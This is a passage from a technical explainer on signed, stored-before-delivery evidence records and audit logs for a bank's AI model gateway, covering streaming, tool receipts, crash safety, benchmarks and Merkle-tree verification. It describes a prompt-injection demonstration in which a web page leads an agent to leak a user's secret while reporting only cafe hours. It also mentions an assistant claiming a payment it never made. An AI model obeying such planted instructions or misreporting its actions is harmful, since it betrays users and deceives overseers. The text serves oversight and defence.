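A third method uses two records. Before sending the first word, the gateway signs an opening record containing the request digest, the policy digest, the time and an identifier. After the last word, it signs a closing record containing the response digest, the decision and whether the answer was complete. If the server crashes partway through, the opening record shows that an answer had begun and under which policy, although it can't show what the customer read. If only the connection fails, the gateway can still sign a closing record marked "interrupted" for the part it sent.

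Neither AEX nor Phala has a signed opening record. Phala's server can send the receipt's identifier before a stream ends, but the customer gets the receipt itself only at the end. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes the closing step more formally. The gateway sends the answer over a channel that authenticates each piece and its position, so a client would reject an inserted, repeated or reordered piece. An attacker can still cut off the end of the answer and leave a valid shorter text. The paper proves that whatever the client has accepted is a genuine beginning of the answer. If the signed final message, which contains a digest, a byte count and a completion marker, also verifies, the client has the whole answer.

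A channel like this usually relies on a secret key that both ends share, so the customer could also have forged the pieces of the answer. The customer can rely on the channel while the answer arrives, but an auditor would need the signed message sent at the end.

| Method | When the customer sees the first word | What remains if the connection fails halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the answer back | After the model finishes | A signed record of the whole answer, including words that never arrived |
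| Sign linked pieces | Immediately | Signed text up to the last checkpoint |
| Opening and closing records | After the gateway signs the opening record | The request and policy, plus a digest of the partial answer if the gateway can still close the record |

The bank should probably use opening and closing records and delay the output slightly. A model may produce an account number in several pieces, such as "4471" and then "9023", and a gateway that checks each piece alone could miss it. If the gateway always holds back the last few dozen characters, it can recognize the whole number before sending any of it. The closing digest must then cover the text the gateway sent after redaction.

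The formats also differ in which parts of the stream they hash. Phala hashes every byte, including the framing that separates the pieces. AEX hashes only the JSON contents of each piece and leaves out the marker that ends the stream. Its digest still changes if a proxy merges two pieces, even when the words stay the same. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance*, the digest does not depend on the boundaries between network packets. The same answer would have a different digest under each scheme, so the record has to specify which one it uses. In *LLM-Stream*, Rosomakho and Pallagatti (2026) propose a common format for streamed answers, which would at least give such schemes the same pieces to hash.

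### Tool calls, refusals and errors

When the assistant pays the rent, it replies "I've paid £900 to your landlord", but the result that matters is the payment. A response digest would match that sentence even if the payments system had received nothing.

An auditor needs the complete transcript to check TRACE's single digest of a session's tool calls, even if only one call is in dispute. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a method in which the software that runs the tools signs a separate receipt for each call. The receipt contains the tool's name, digests of the input and output, the number of results and the time. The software also uses fixed rules for each tool to copy facts such as names, prices and dates from the tool's output.

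Another program then compares the model's answer with the receipts. If the model reports five results and the receipt has three, the program flags the difference. It also flags an answer that cites a nonexistent receipt or omits a call that took place. For the bank, this would catch an assistant that announced a payment it had never made, but not a faulty payments tool that reported success without moving the money.

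The IETF's *XAIP Receipts* (2026), a draft format for tool calls, adds a second signature. The agent that ran the tool and the caller that requested it both sign the same content, so neither can later present a different version as the one they agreed on.

Refusals look alike to a customer but can have quite different causes:

- The model declines to answer. This is an ordinary response, and its digest covers the text of the refusal.
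- The gateway blocks the question before it reaches the model. There is no model output, but the customer still receives a message.
- Something breaks, such as a model server that doesn't reply in time.

AIR doesn't cover the last two. If the API returns errors as JSON objects, AEX can sign them the same way it signs answers. The July version of Chueayen's IETF draft, *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), distinguishes a blocked request from a "suppressed" one, which the gateway stopped because the agent appeared to be stuck in a loop. Each XAIP receipt shows whether the call succeeded, and for a failed call it can include a digest of a standard failure description in place of a result.

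The record also needs an explicit value for a missing output. If the gateway blocks a question and hashes an empty string as the model's "output", the record looks the same as one for a model that ran and returned nothing. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance* treats an empty response from a model that ran as valid and successful. The bank's record should therefore have a separate status for blocked questions, such as "blocked before the model", and the response digest should still cover the message the customer received.

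### Code changes

Suppose the bank's engineers use a coding agent to maintain the gateway, and account numbers start appearing in answers again. The bank keeps its code in Git, a version-control system that saves each set of changes as a commit with its own identifier. An engineer traces the fault to one commit and wants to know which agent made the change, with which model, and whether anyone reviewed it.

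A TRACE record of the agent's session wouldn't help the engineer much. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, examined TRACE version 0.2 and found that it describes an execution but doesn't bind it to the commit or release that the session produced. The digest of the tool calls may cover the command that saved the change, but the engineer starts with only a commit identifier, and nobody can work backwards from a digest to the session.

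Kainan and Hershman therefore propose a statement whose subject is the result, in this case a commit. It lists every agent session that edited the code, with the location and digest of each session's log, and names the models and tools, the person responsible and any reviewers. In their example, three sessions contribute to one commit.

Tying a commit to the record is harder than signing a chat response because the commit identifier doesn't exist while the agent is working. Software outside the agent therefore has to collect the logs and sign the statement afterwards. Git users also often rewrite commits before sharing them, which changes the identifiers. Kainan and Hershman recommend waiting until the change reaches the company's main branch.

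The bank could then refuse to release any code without a valid statement. This would stop a change with no evidence, but it wouldn't reveal a missing session. If an engineer ran a second agent on a laptop that wasn't sending logs, the statement would list only the first agent and still verify. The statement also doesn't show which session wrote which line, a feature the paper leaves for future work.

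Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells the kind of registry that would store these statements. Their paper describes the components but doesn't report a system in operation.

### Is it the model's answer?

Suppose two customers ask about their rent at the same moment, and a bug in the bank's serving code swaps their answers. For each customer, the gateway computes a digest of the question and of the answer it sends, then signs the record. An auditor who has both questions and both answers will find that every digest matches, even though both customers received the wrong answer.

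The two digests in an AIR receipt identify an input and an output, but Tsyrulnikov writes that they "do not prove that the response is the model's output for that input". The workload calculates both digests itself and determines which bytes count as the request and the response. These may differ from the bytes the model processed, since the software usually converts text into tokens first. The answer could also have come from a cache, or from a smaller model used when the main one was busy.

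The auditor can't confirm a swap by running the model again. Tsyrulnikov notes that production systems on graphics chips generally don't reproduce an answer bit for bit, even with the same weights, question and settings. A different answer on the second run would therefore prove nothing. The auditor has to rely on a review of the attested code between the model and the gateway, and in this case the reviewers would have needed to find the bug that swapped the answers.

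## Why is the evidence stored before the response is returned, and what does that cost?

After the bank's gateway redacts the answer and signs the evidence record, it has to save the record and send the answer to the customer. It can do these in either order, and the server could crash between the two steps.

Suppose the gateway sends the answer before storing the record. The customer reads it at 09:12:40, and the server loses power a moment later with the record still in memory. After the restart, the bank has no evidence that it gave this answer, and the rest of the log doesn't show that a record is missing. Each record in such a log usually contains a digest of the previous one, so deleting a record from the middle breaks the chain, but losing the newest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds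 $450 shortly before the database crashes. The log passes verification, but an auditor can't find out from it who authorized the refund.

Now suppose the gateway commits the record first, writing it to storage that survives a crash. If the server then crashes before returning the response, the bank has a record of an answer the customer never received. The customer's app shows an error and sends the request again with the same identifier. The gateway finds the record stored under that identifier and returns the original result without creating a second record. A retry can't repair a crash that happens when the response is sent first, because the only copy of the record is gone.

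The retry works only if the bank has also saved the answer, because the record holds only a digest and running the model again might produce different text. The bank must therefore add the answer to its encrypted conversation archive before returning it.

Beshane uses the term "commit contradiction" for this constraint, that a system can't guarantee that evidence survives a crash if it answers before storing any. Logging in the background shortens the interval in which a crash can lose evidence but doesn't remove it. Storing first also leaves an interval because, as Shaw points out, no protocol can store a record and deliver an answer in a single step over an unreliable network. A crash in that interval leaves a record of an answer that was never delivered, but the evidence isn't lost.

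### A receipt that the customer keeps

Storing the record first would be useful even if servers never crashed, because it lets the gateway add a signed commit receipt to the result envelope. The receipt confirms that the gateway has stored the record, and it includes the record's digest. If the customer complains in September, the auditor can present the receipt and demand the matching record. The bank can't claim that it never made one, and it can't substitute another, because the digest would differ.

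At 09:12:40 the bank doesn't know which of the day's answers will lead to complaints. If it wrote its records in the evening, someone could look through the answers first and leave out the embarrassing ones. If the gateway returns a receipt with every answer, the bank is committed to each record before anyone knows which answers will matter. The bank can still delete a record later, but the customer will still have signed proof that it existed.

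As with Phala's receipts, the bank's app has to save each receipt when it arrives. It should also warn the customer when an answer comes without one. Otherwise the gateway could omit the receipts for records that the bank didn't want to keep.

### The same rule in databases

For decades, databases have used write-ahead logging, in which the database writes a description of each change to a log and forces the log onto the disk before reporting the change as complete. After a crash, it uses the log to restore every change it had reported as complete. Shaw cites a 1992 paper on ARIES, a database recovery method, for this rule.

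Many databases let operators relax the rule for speed. Crunchy Data's *Asynchronous Commit*, a copy of part of the PostgreSQL manual, describes a setting that lets the database report success before the log has reached the disk. The manual warns against this setting if the client will take "external actions" that rely on the database remembering the change. An AI gateway's clients nearly always take such actions, such as showing a customer the answer or sending a payment.

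Shaw tested both settings on Oathpost, a service that decides whether AI agents may call tools and stores each decision in PostgreSQL before answering. The experiment covered 13 kinds of fault, such as a killed database, a broken network connection and a full disk, plus a control with no faults. Each condition ran five times. Afterwards, a separate checker compared the 125,112 decisions that clients had received with those in the database and found none missing.

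Shaw then switched on the faster setting and killed the database in five more runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, for a total of seven, yet every log still passed verification. The result shows that the checker could detect a loss. An operator could easily introduce the problem, since the two versions differ by one database setting.

The evidence is somewhat limited because everything ran on one laptop, the faults stopped programs but never cut the power, and Shaw wrote both the service and the checker.

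In the same experiment, the client never got a reply to 287 requests that the service had recorded. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time Oathpost's own client software would have timed out. Like an AIREP Decision, a stored record here doesn't show that anyone received the decision or acted on it.

### Tool calls need a record before and after

A payment needs more care than an answer, because the bank can send an answer twice without harm. When a customer asks the assistant to pay £900 in rent, the gateway would go through these steps:

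1. It commits a decision record, which shows that it allowed the payment, under which policy, and with what payment identifier.
2. It sends the instruction, with the same identifier, to the payments system.
3. The payments system carries out the instruction and reports the outcome.
4. The gateway commits an outcome record.
5. The customer sees "I've paid £900 to your landlord".

If the gateway made only the later record, a crash between the second and fourth steps could mean the money was sent with no record of who allowed it. If it made only the earlier one, an auditor would know that the bank had allowed the payment but not whether it went through. With both, the restarted gateway can look for a decision record that has no matching outcome and check what happened to that payment.

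In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured what each part of this procedure contributes. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Xu interrupted simulated agents while they added alerts, updated support tickets and moved cases between states. The full version of the software recorded each action before sending it, gave it a fixed identifier that the receiving system checked for duplicates, and queried that system about unfinished actions after a crash. Three simpler versions didn't keep such records or recognize repeated requests.

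In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, each simpler version duplicated an action in 117, while the full version never did. Xu then turned off only the step that checks the receiving system to see what happened. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the agent crashed just after acting, the software couldn't tell whether the action had taken place. The identifier stops the bank from paying the landlord twice, but somebody still has to check whether the payment went through.

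Even the simpler versions never repeated a change to a case's state, because the receiving system accepted the change only if the case was in the expected starting state. A payments system could offer similar protection by rejecting a second payment for the same bill.

Storage can also fail between the third and fourth steps. This is harder to handle because the money has already moved, so the gateway can no longer refuse to go ahead without a record. In 75 of 100 trials where Xu made the evidence writes fail, the software had already sent the action but left it marked as unfinished, because it wouldn't report completion without evidence. The bank would need to keep trying to store the outcome and to confirm it with the payments system.

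On Linux, Xu's full version ran 42 operations a second, compared with 319 for the version with the fewest safeguards. The experiment doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from storing records and how much from the other safeguards. It also used a small simulated target on one machine, with inputs from only 24 invented cases.

Janus (Arslan, 2026), an open-source system for agents that handle money, applies the same order under the name "evidence before effect". Its proxy for tool calls holds each outgoing action in an outbox until the record of the decision is on disk. Arslan killed the coordinating program at every transition in a series of test workflows, 144 times in one set-up and 81 in another. Each workflow resumed and reached the same result as an uninterrupted run.

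However, the proxy doesn't pass its identifier on to the tool. If a crash interrupts the release of a payment, the tool may receive the instruction twice, and it has no identifier to compare. Storing the decision first gives the bank good evidence about both instructions, but the payments system still has to recognize the second as a repeat.

### RuntimeGuard-AI V2

Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI V2, whose policy digests came up earlier, is a prototype built around the storage order. It first appeared in August 2026. An earlier version logged in the background, and Beshane acknowledges that the released code didn't reproduce the performance claimed for it. V2 drops that design and makes smaller claims. It handles a request in six steps:

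1. Evaluate: It applies the policy to the request.
2. Number: It takes a lock, which only one request can hold at a time, and gives the record the next number in the sequence.
3. Append: It adds the record to a log file with a checksum. The record contains digests and a few details but not the prompt.
4. Synchronize: It asks the operating system to force the record onto the disk.
5. Sign: It signs a commit receipt with the request's identifier and digest, the record's digest and number, and a flag called `durable`.
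6. Return: It sends the decision and the receipt to the caller.

The fourth step matters because a program that writes to a file usually only passes the data to the operating system, which keeps it in memory and writes it to disk later. Until then, the data normally survives if the program crashes but is lost if the machine loses power.

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 has three storage modes. In buffered mode it skips the fourth step, and the receipt contains `durable=false`. In data-sync mode it waits for the record's contents to reach the disk, and in full-sync mode it also waits for the file's remaining metadata. Both produce `durable=true`. With many logging systems a caller can't tell whether the system waited for the disk, but here other software can check the flag. For example, the bank's payments system could refuse any instruction whose receipt contains `durable=false`.

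The flag is only as reliable as the storage underneath, and some disks confirm a write before they have finished it. Even if the bank runs the gateway inside a TEE, its administrators still control the disk, which is outside the TEE, and could make the machine confirm writes that never happened. The customer's receipt would then be the only evidence. "Durable" also refers to storage on one machine, so a fire in the server room would destroy the records even if their flags were set to true.

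If the evidence is also copied to a second server, the copy must arrive before the response is returned, or a crash can still lose evidence for a response already sent. Janus can copy its log to a standby server. When Arslan killed the main server mid-operation and switched to the standby, one confirmed write in 40 was missing, yet the log still passed verification.

### Write failures, retries and restarts

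If RuntimeGuard-AI V2 can't append or synchronize a record, it stops accepting requests. Skipping the failed record and continuing with the next number would leave a gap in the log, and after a restart the software would have to either hide the gap or reject the log.

When a request arrives with an identifier that the log already contains, the prototype compares the digests. If the content is the same, it returns the original decision and an identical receipt. If the content differs, it rejects the request, since otherwise a caller could reuse an old identifier for a new request. Two copies of the same request may arrive at once, before either has a record, so the prototype checks for the identifier again once it has the lock, and only the first copy produces a record.

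Shaw read Oathpost's code and found that the service stores a decision and the information it needs to recognize retries in two separate steps. If the database connection fails at the wrong moment, the service can report an error for a decision that the database has stored, and a retry would then produce a second record. Shaw recommends writing both in one step. In the tests, one request received an error although its record existed, but the test program never retried, so nobody has observed a duplicate from this cause.

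After a restart, RuntimeGuard-AI V2 reads its whole log and removes the last record if it is incomplete. This is safe in the synchronized modes because the software would never have sent a receipt for an incomplete record. If any complete record is damaged, or a number is missing from the sequence, the software does not open the log.

Recovering 100,000 records took just under a second. At its top synchronized speed of about 243 records a second, the prototype would write that many in seven minutes and 21 million in a full day. Recovery time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records, so if that trend continued, a restart at the end of the day would take more than three minutes. The bank would probably want to start a new log every hour or so.

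### What the benchmark measured

Beshane ran the prototype on one Apple M4 Pro computer. The benchmark compared the three storage modes with policy evaluation alone, using one, four or eight threads (requests in progress at the same time) and three sizes of prompt. Beshane ran each combination 20 times in random order, with 1,000 measured requests each time. These are the results for four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

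| Mode | `durable` flag | Median time | Slowest 1% took at least | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only, no record | None | 0.94 microseconds | 3.1 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered | False | 142 microseconds | 238 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Data sync | True | 16.0 milliseconds | 34.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Full sync | True | 16.0 milliseconds | 29.7 milliseconds | 244 |

Making and signing a record takes only a seventh of a millisecond, though that is about 150 times as long as evaluating this very simple policy. Waiting for the disk then makes the request more than 100 times slower still.

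Most of the 16 milliseconds is spent waiting in a queue. A synchronized request took about 4 milliseconds with one thread, 16 with four and 32 with eight, while the total stayed near 243 requests a second. Each disk write takes about 4 milliseconds, and the lock forces requests to go one at a time. A customer sending a request to an idle gateway would wait about 4 milliseconds, and the fourth in line would wait about 16.

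The benchmark used one machine and one policy made of text patterns, with no language model or network. Each thread waited for its answer before sending another request. Real customers don't do this, so the results don't show how long the queue would become if requests arrived faster than the disk could store their records. The figures are best read as a measure of how much a synchronized write slows request handling on that one computer.

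In Oathpost, the disk accounted for a much smaller part of the delay. Adding one record locked the log for about 13 milliseconds, of which only about 2.5 were spent waiting for the disk. The rest was spent exchanging messages with the database and preparing the record. The database ran on the same laptop as the service, and Shaw estimates that moving it just 3 milliseconds away would roughly halve the rate at which each log could take records, because the service exchanges four messages with the database for every record. Sending fewer messages would therefore help a service like Oathpost more than a faster disk would, though a faster disk would help the prototype on Beshane's machine.

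### Serving 1,000 requests a second

Suppose the bank's assistant has to handle 1,000 requests a second at busy times. At 243 synchronized writes a second,

1,000 ÷ 243 ≈ 4.1,

so the bank needs either five separate logs or an average of more than four records in each write.

Each separate log needs its own lock and its own sequence of numbers. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 can spread its records over several files, but this doesn't help because the files all share one lock. Separate logs on one machine may also compete for the same disk and processor. When Shaw went from one log to 16 on the same laptop, the total rose less than threefold, from 77 records a second to 215. The bank in this example could keep one log on each of its ten servers. If the servers all matched Beshane's computer, together they could store about 2,430 records a second. An auditor would then need to know that there were ten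 logs and ask for all of them.

The alternative is group commit, which puts several records into each write. About four more requests arrive during each 4-millisecond write. The gateway collects their records, stores them together in the next write, and only then sends the answers. A request would wait for the current write to finish and then for its own, a total of 4 to 8 milliseconds if a slightly larger write takes no longer. That is less than the 16 milliseconds in the benchmark, and each record is still on disk before its answer goes out. However, one failed write would delay all the answers that depended on it.

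Beshane's prototype doesn't use group commit for synchronized writes, although it does sign large batches of records for auditors after storing them. Shaw proposes group commit for Oathpost but hasn't measured it. Janus uses it, and Arslan reports 195,393 log entries a second from 256 simultaneous sources. That would be 800 times Beshane's figure, but Arslan warns that the test ran on a virtual disk that may have confirmed writes before making them. The test shows that the software can organize batches at that speed, but a real disk might not keep up.

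### Compared with the model's own time

In Arslan's tests with a lending assistant, the language model took a median of 1.2 to 1.4 seconds per loan application, so one synchronized write of 16 milliseconds would add a little over 1%. The customer would hardly notice the delay, even if the bank streamed the answer and had to store an opening record before sending the first word.

But a complete workflow needs more than one write. For the same loan applications, Janus took a median of 81 to 126 milliseconds to record and check all the steps, or roughly 6% to 10% of the model's time. The delay would be proportionally larger for an agent that makes many quick tool calls between short model outputs. Still, the limit on requests per second is likely to become a problem for a busy bank sooner than the delay does, because the model's longer running time makes the delay less noticeable but doesn't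 raise the limit.

### When the bank can't store the record

A fail-closed gateway returns a response only if the record has been stored, while a fail-open gateway returns it either way. If the bank chooses fail-closed, its assistant will stop answering when the disk is full, just as it would if the model broke.

In Shaw's tests, when the storage for evidence filled up, Oathpost used the last free space within a few seconds and then refused every request. It recovered within about a second once space was available again. When Shaw delayed every message to and from the database by 50 milliseconds, only about one in eight requests sent during the fault received a decision. A database that seems only slow to its administrators could therefore take the assistant offline.

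Oathpost lets an operator choose fail-open or fail-closed separately for each role an agent plays. Under the fail-open option, the client software writes a "gap marker" to its own disk before making a call without a decision. Shaw ran 17,810 calls through this software while killing the database, the decision service or a cache. No call in a fail-closed role went ahead without a recorded approval, and every fail-open call left a decision or a gap marker. In 65 cases it left both, because the client timed out before the decision arrived. Anyone counting unapproved calls would have to exclude these cases.

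Oathpost fails open by default, so an operator who wants the stronger guarantee has to enable it. cMCP's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* describes a related choice, in which an operator can set the gateway either to fail closed or only to issue a warning when its hardware attestation has expired.

It makes sense for the bank to decide by how much harm a lost record would do. A payment of £900 should wait for a synchronized record, and if storage is down, the customer can pay later or through another channel. A question about branch opening hours could go ahead with buffered evidence, since a power cut would at worst erase the records of the last few seconds of harmless answers. The rent question is less clear. The answer is easy to repeat, but it contains account details, and the bank has told its auditor that it can show how it redacted each one. A team that keeps records mainly to find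 bugs could also use buffered evidence, because it can tolerate a few missing records.

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 fixes the storage mode for each log, so a bank that wanted both modes would have to run two logs. The bank would also have to measure how often the buffered log loses records. A log missing 1% of its records may be fine for finding bugs, but only if somebody knows about the loss. Shaw cites a company whose language model gateway logged in the background and lost data in production without warning.

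### Declaring data before it leaves

Storing the evidence first can protect a customer's privacy as well as an auditor's evidence. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., November 2026) describes CORDE, a system for AI agents that run inside a TEE. An agent often has to send information out, for example in a web search, and the user can't see what it sends. CORDE keeps everything derived from the user's data inside the TEE until the agent has committed a declaration of the exact data, the recipient and the reason. A ledger in a separate TEE stores the declaration and signs its reply. If the commit fails, the data doesn't leave.

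Shiina and colleagues built this rule into the programming tools. The function that sends data outside accepts only a special type of value, which the library creates only after the ledger has confirmed the declaration. A programmer who forgets to declare something gets an error before the program runs. Another tool checks the surrounding code for ways to leak data through files or network connections.

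In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to another address. The agent followed them, but its answer mentioned only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user could find the secret in the declaration of the outgoing request. An ordinary evidence record with only digests would have been much less useful, because the user wouldn't have known what to compare the digests with.

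The team measured the delay on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. An average task involved 18.5 tool calls, each with its own declaration. A declaration took 43 milliseconds, longer than Beshane's synchronized write, because it travels over a network and at least two of the ledger's three servers must agree on it. The average task took 154 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the model, so the declarations added only 0.44%. The model completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without CORDE, so the results are good evidence about delay but not about how a capable agent would behave.

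In a separate test, the ledger handled at most about 880 declarations a second. With 64 clients sending at once, 95% of declarations took 153 milliseconds or less. With 256 clients, that time rose to 399 milliseconds, while the number of declarations handled per second hardly changed. Shiina and colleagues estimate that one ledger could serve about 7,300 AppWorld tasks at the same time, and larger services could run several ledgers.

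They also made commits fail on purpose and confirmed that the corresponding data didn't go out. In the AppWorld runs, all 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services had a matching declaration. A developer could easily get the order wrong, because CCF, the software the ledger runs on, normally replies before its servers have agreed to store an entry. The team had to make it wait for that agreement, or the agent could have released data based on a declaration that a crash might still erase.

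CORDE's users depend heavily on the ledger staying up. If one of the three servers fails, the other two can continue. If too many fail together, the ledger's keys are lost, and a replacement can't authenticate the old declarations. Users then get an error rather than an incomplete list, so they aren't misled, but the error doesn't show them where their data went.

### One signature for a whole session

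cMCP adds each tool call to its log as the call happens, as Siddique explains, but with its default of one signed record per session, the signature comes late. In return, the gateway avoids signing hundreds of small records.

A bank customer who pays rent at 09:00, in a session that ends at noon, therefore has no signed record of the payment for three hours. If the server crashes at 10:00 and the signing key is lost with the gateway's memory, the session may never get its signature. An administrator who regretted a payment could switch the server off before noon to try to prevent the signature.

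For payments, the bank should therefore switch to one signed record per call. It would also need the gateway to store the record and give the customer a copy before confirming the payment.

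## How does an outsider check a record and notice a missing one?

Suppose the bank's customer complains in September that the assistant revealed their full account number on 3 June. The customer's app saved the answer and the commit receipt at the time, and the bank gives the auditor the evidence record, its salts and the hardware quote. A program can check this one record with a fixed procedure. Detecting that the bank has left a record out is much harder, because the auditor has nothing to run the program on.

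### Four checks in a fixed order

Tsyrulnikov defines a procedure for AIR receipts that would also suit the bank's record. The checking program stops at the first failure:

1. Structure: The file must be the right kind of signed envelope, no larger than 65,536 bytes, with the one permitted signature algorithm and nothing in the header that the signature doesn't cover.
2. Signature: It must verify with a public key that the auditor already trusts.
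3. Claims: Every required field must be present, with the right type and length, and no field may be unknown or repeated.
4. The auditor's own rules: The values must be the ones the auditor expects.

For the rent answer, the fourth check requires the model digest to be 5d90…1b, the policy digest to be b46c…02 and the mode to be "enforcing". The salted digest of the customer's saved answer must also match the response digest. AIR also lets a verifier reject receipts older than a set limit. A payments system might set that limit at one minute, but an auditor checking the record in September has to turn this rule off and instead check that the record's time falls within the period when version 7 was in force.

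During the first two checks, the program treats the record's contents as raw bytes and doesn't read even the policy label. Until the signature passes, anybody could have written those bytes, and attackers often find security bugs in code that decodes complicated data. A program that reads the contents early might also act on them, for example by fetching a key from an address that a forger put there.

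AIR's reference software comes with 19 test receipts, 17 of them deliberately faulty. Each faulty receipt should fail at a particular check. A receipt with the wrong key should fail at the second check, one with a model digest of all zeros at the third, and one with an out-of-date timestamp at the fourth. An auditor can test a checking program on these receipts before relying on it.

### Where the trusted key comes from

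Some formats deliver the public key along with the signature. Each of the small receipts that Chueayen specifies, for example, contains a copy of the issuer's key. A forger could generate a new key pair, invent a record, sign it and attach the matching public key, and the signature would verify. Chueayen explains that checking a receipt only against its attached key shows that nobody has changed the receipt since it was signed, but not who signed it. The verifier has to get the issuer's key some other way and confirm that the attached key matches it.

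The bank's auditor checks the hardware quote against the chip maker's certificates, then takes the key from the quote. Without a quote, the auditor could use a key the bank published before the complaint, preferably from a copy someone else saved.

### Record only, or record plus platform

Tsyrulnikov requires a program that prints "verified" to report which of two levels of assurance it reached. At the lower level, the program has completed only the four checks above, so the auditor knows that whoever holds the key signed a well-formed record with the expected values. At the higher level, it has also completed the platform check, so the auditor can attribute the record to approved software inside a TEE.

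A summary can easily hide the difference. Suppose the bank's compliance team runs the lower-level checks every night, using a key from the bank's own settings, and sends the auditor a report listing 100,000 passed checks. The report would look the same if a modified gateway had signed the records with that key.

### Old records presented as new

A record can pass all these checks and still be a copy of one that somebody has already used. Suppose the payments system requires a signed decision before it moves money. An attacker who copied the decision for May's rent could send it again in June, and the signature would still be valid. Either of AIR's defences would stop this. The payments system can refuse any identifier it has already accepted, or it can accept only a decision that contains the nonce, a random challenge that the payments system itself issued.

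The challenge gives stronger protection than identifiers alone. With only identifiers, a compromised gateway could sign decisions in advance, each with a new identifier, and release them later. It can't do this when each signed decision must include a challenge that it hasn't received yet.

But a challenge is useful only to the party that issued it. An auditor who reads a record dated 3 June in September finds a random number and can't tell whether the customer's app sent it that day or the bank made it up in August. The customer can confirm the number, but then the auditor has to trust the customer and the phone's clock. A new challenge from the auditor wouldn't help, because the gateway could include it only in a new record. To show that the record existed in June, the auditor needs evidence from somebody outside the bank who received the record or its digest at the time.

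### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A genuine record also gives the auditor little information about the other records. If the auditor asks for every record from 3 June and receives 100,000 that all pass, the assistant may still have given 100,001 answers that day, one of which is missing from the set.

The hash chains in the previous section are one defence. Shaw gives the rule for Oathpost's chain, which is in essence

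*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *recordᵢ*),

so each digest depends on every record up to that point. If someone outside the bank holds a copy of the latest digest, the bank can't change or remove any earlier record unnoticed. If nobody does, whoever keeps the log and its signing key can delete a record and recompute everything after it. They can also cut off the newest records, which is known as a truncation attack.

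A chain is also a slow way to check one record, because the auditor has to recompute every digest from that record to the latest. A Merkle tree needs far fewer. The bank computes a digest of each record, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
                /          \
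          N1-4                N5-8
         /    \              /    \
      N1-2    N3-4        N5-6    N7-8
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     L1  L2  L3  L4      L5  L6  L7  L8
```

To prove that record 6 is in the tree, the bank supplies the record and three digests: L5, N7-8 and N1-4. The auditor then computes

L6 = *H*(record 6)

N5-6 = *H*(L5 ‖ L6)

N5-8 = *H*(N5-6 ‖ N7-8)

root = *H*(N1-4 ‖ N5-8)

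and compares the result with the root that the bank signed. If the bank had changed record 6, L6 would differ and so would everything above it. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven records, which belong to other customers.

Doubling the number of records adds one digest to the proof. A proof for 100,000 records has 17 digests, because 17 is the smallest power of two that covers them (2^16 is 65,536 and 2^17 is 131,072). At 32 bytes each, the 17 digests take up 544 bytes, while a list of all 100,000 record digests would take up 3.2 megabytes.

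### From the customer's receipt to a signed batch

RuntimeGuard-AI V2, the prototype that Beshane built around storing evidence first, groups its stored records into batches and signs a statement for each. The statement contains the Merkle root, the number of records, the first and last sequence numbers, the policy's descriptor and a digest of the previous statement. If the bank used this design, the auditor would start from the customer's commit receipt:

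1. Verify the receipt with a trusted key. It contains the record's digest and its sequence number, 4118.
2. Get record 4118 from the bank and check that its digest matches.
3. Find the batch that covers this number, say 4000 to 4999. Verify its signature and compare its policy digest with the record's.
4. Work out where the record should be, which is 4118 − 4000 = 118 places after the first, and check the Merkle proof for that position.
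5. Confirm that the batch begins where the previous one ended and contains the digest of the previous statement.

The fourth step ties the record to its number, so the bank can't use a proof for another position. When a level of the tree has an odd number of digests, the prototype duplicates the last one, so without a signed total, a tree with three records could have the same root as one with four.

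Signing and checking records takes little time. On Beshane's computer, building and signing a batch of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. The prototype does this after returning its decisions, so no caller had to wait for it. Checking one proof took about 4 microseconds, and checking the signature on the statement took about 26.

### What the bank could still hide

Beshane names three things that an operator can still do without outside help:

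- Drop records before sealing a batch: If the bank deletes the newest record before it signs the batch, there is no gap in the numbers and no broken link.
- Restore an older copy: The bank replaces Tuesday's log with Monday's backup. Everything in the backup verifies, and Tuesday's records are gone.
- Show different histories to different people: The bank signs two versions of Tuesday's batch, giving one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. Each version is valid, so neither recipient notices anything until they compare.

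A customer with a commit receipt can expose any of these for their own record, but the auditor can't count on customers to come forward. A TEE stops administrators from signing with the gateway's key, but they can still delete files or restore a backup. They could also run two approved gateways, each with its own key and a valid quote, and tell the auditor about only one.

### Giving the history to someone else

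The usual remedy is a transparency log, an append-only list that somebody other than the bank maintains. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), published by the IETF as RFC 9943, defines a general version called SCITT. The bank sends the log a signed statement. If the record is too sensitive to share, the statement can cover only a digest of it. The log's operator verifies the signature, adds the statement and returns a signed proof of inclusion. The standard calls this proof a "receipt", but it is different from an AIR receipt or a commit receipt. Anyone who trusts the log's key can check the proof offline.

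If the bank restored Monday's backup, the log would still contain Tuesday's entries. The bank would also find it harder to show the auditor and the regulator different histories, since both could look at the same log. This works only if the log is independent of the bank, because the bank could rewrite its own log or show two versions of it.

An independent operator could also show different histories to different readers, which the standard calls equivocation and forbids. To detect it, outside witnesses can sign the log's root at intervals, each after checking that the new tree extends the last one it signed. If the log needs several signatures for every root, its operator can't maintain two histories unless enough witnesses cooperate or fail to check. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) builds on a log of this kind.

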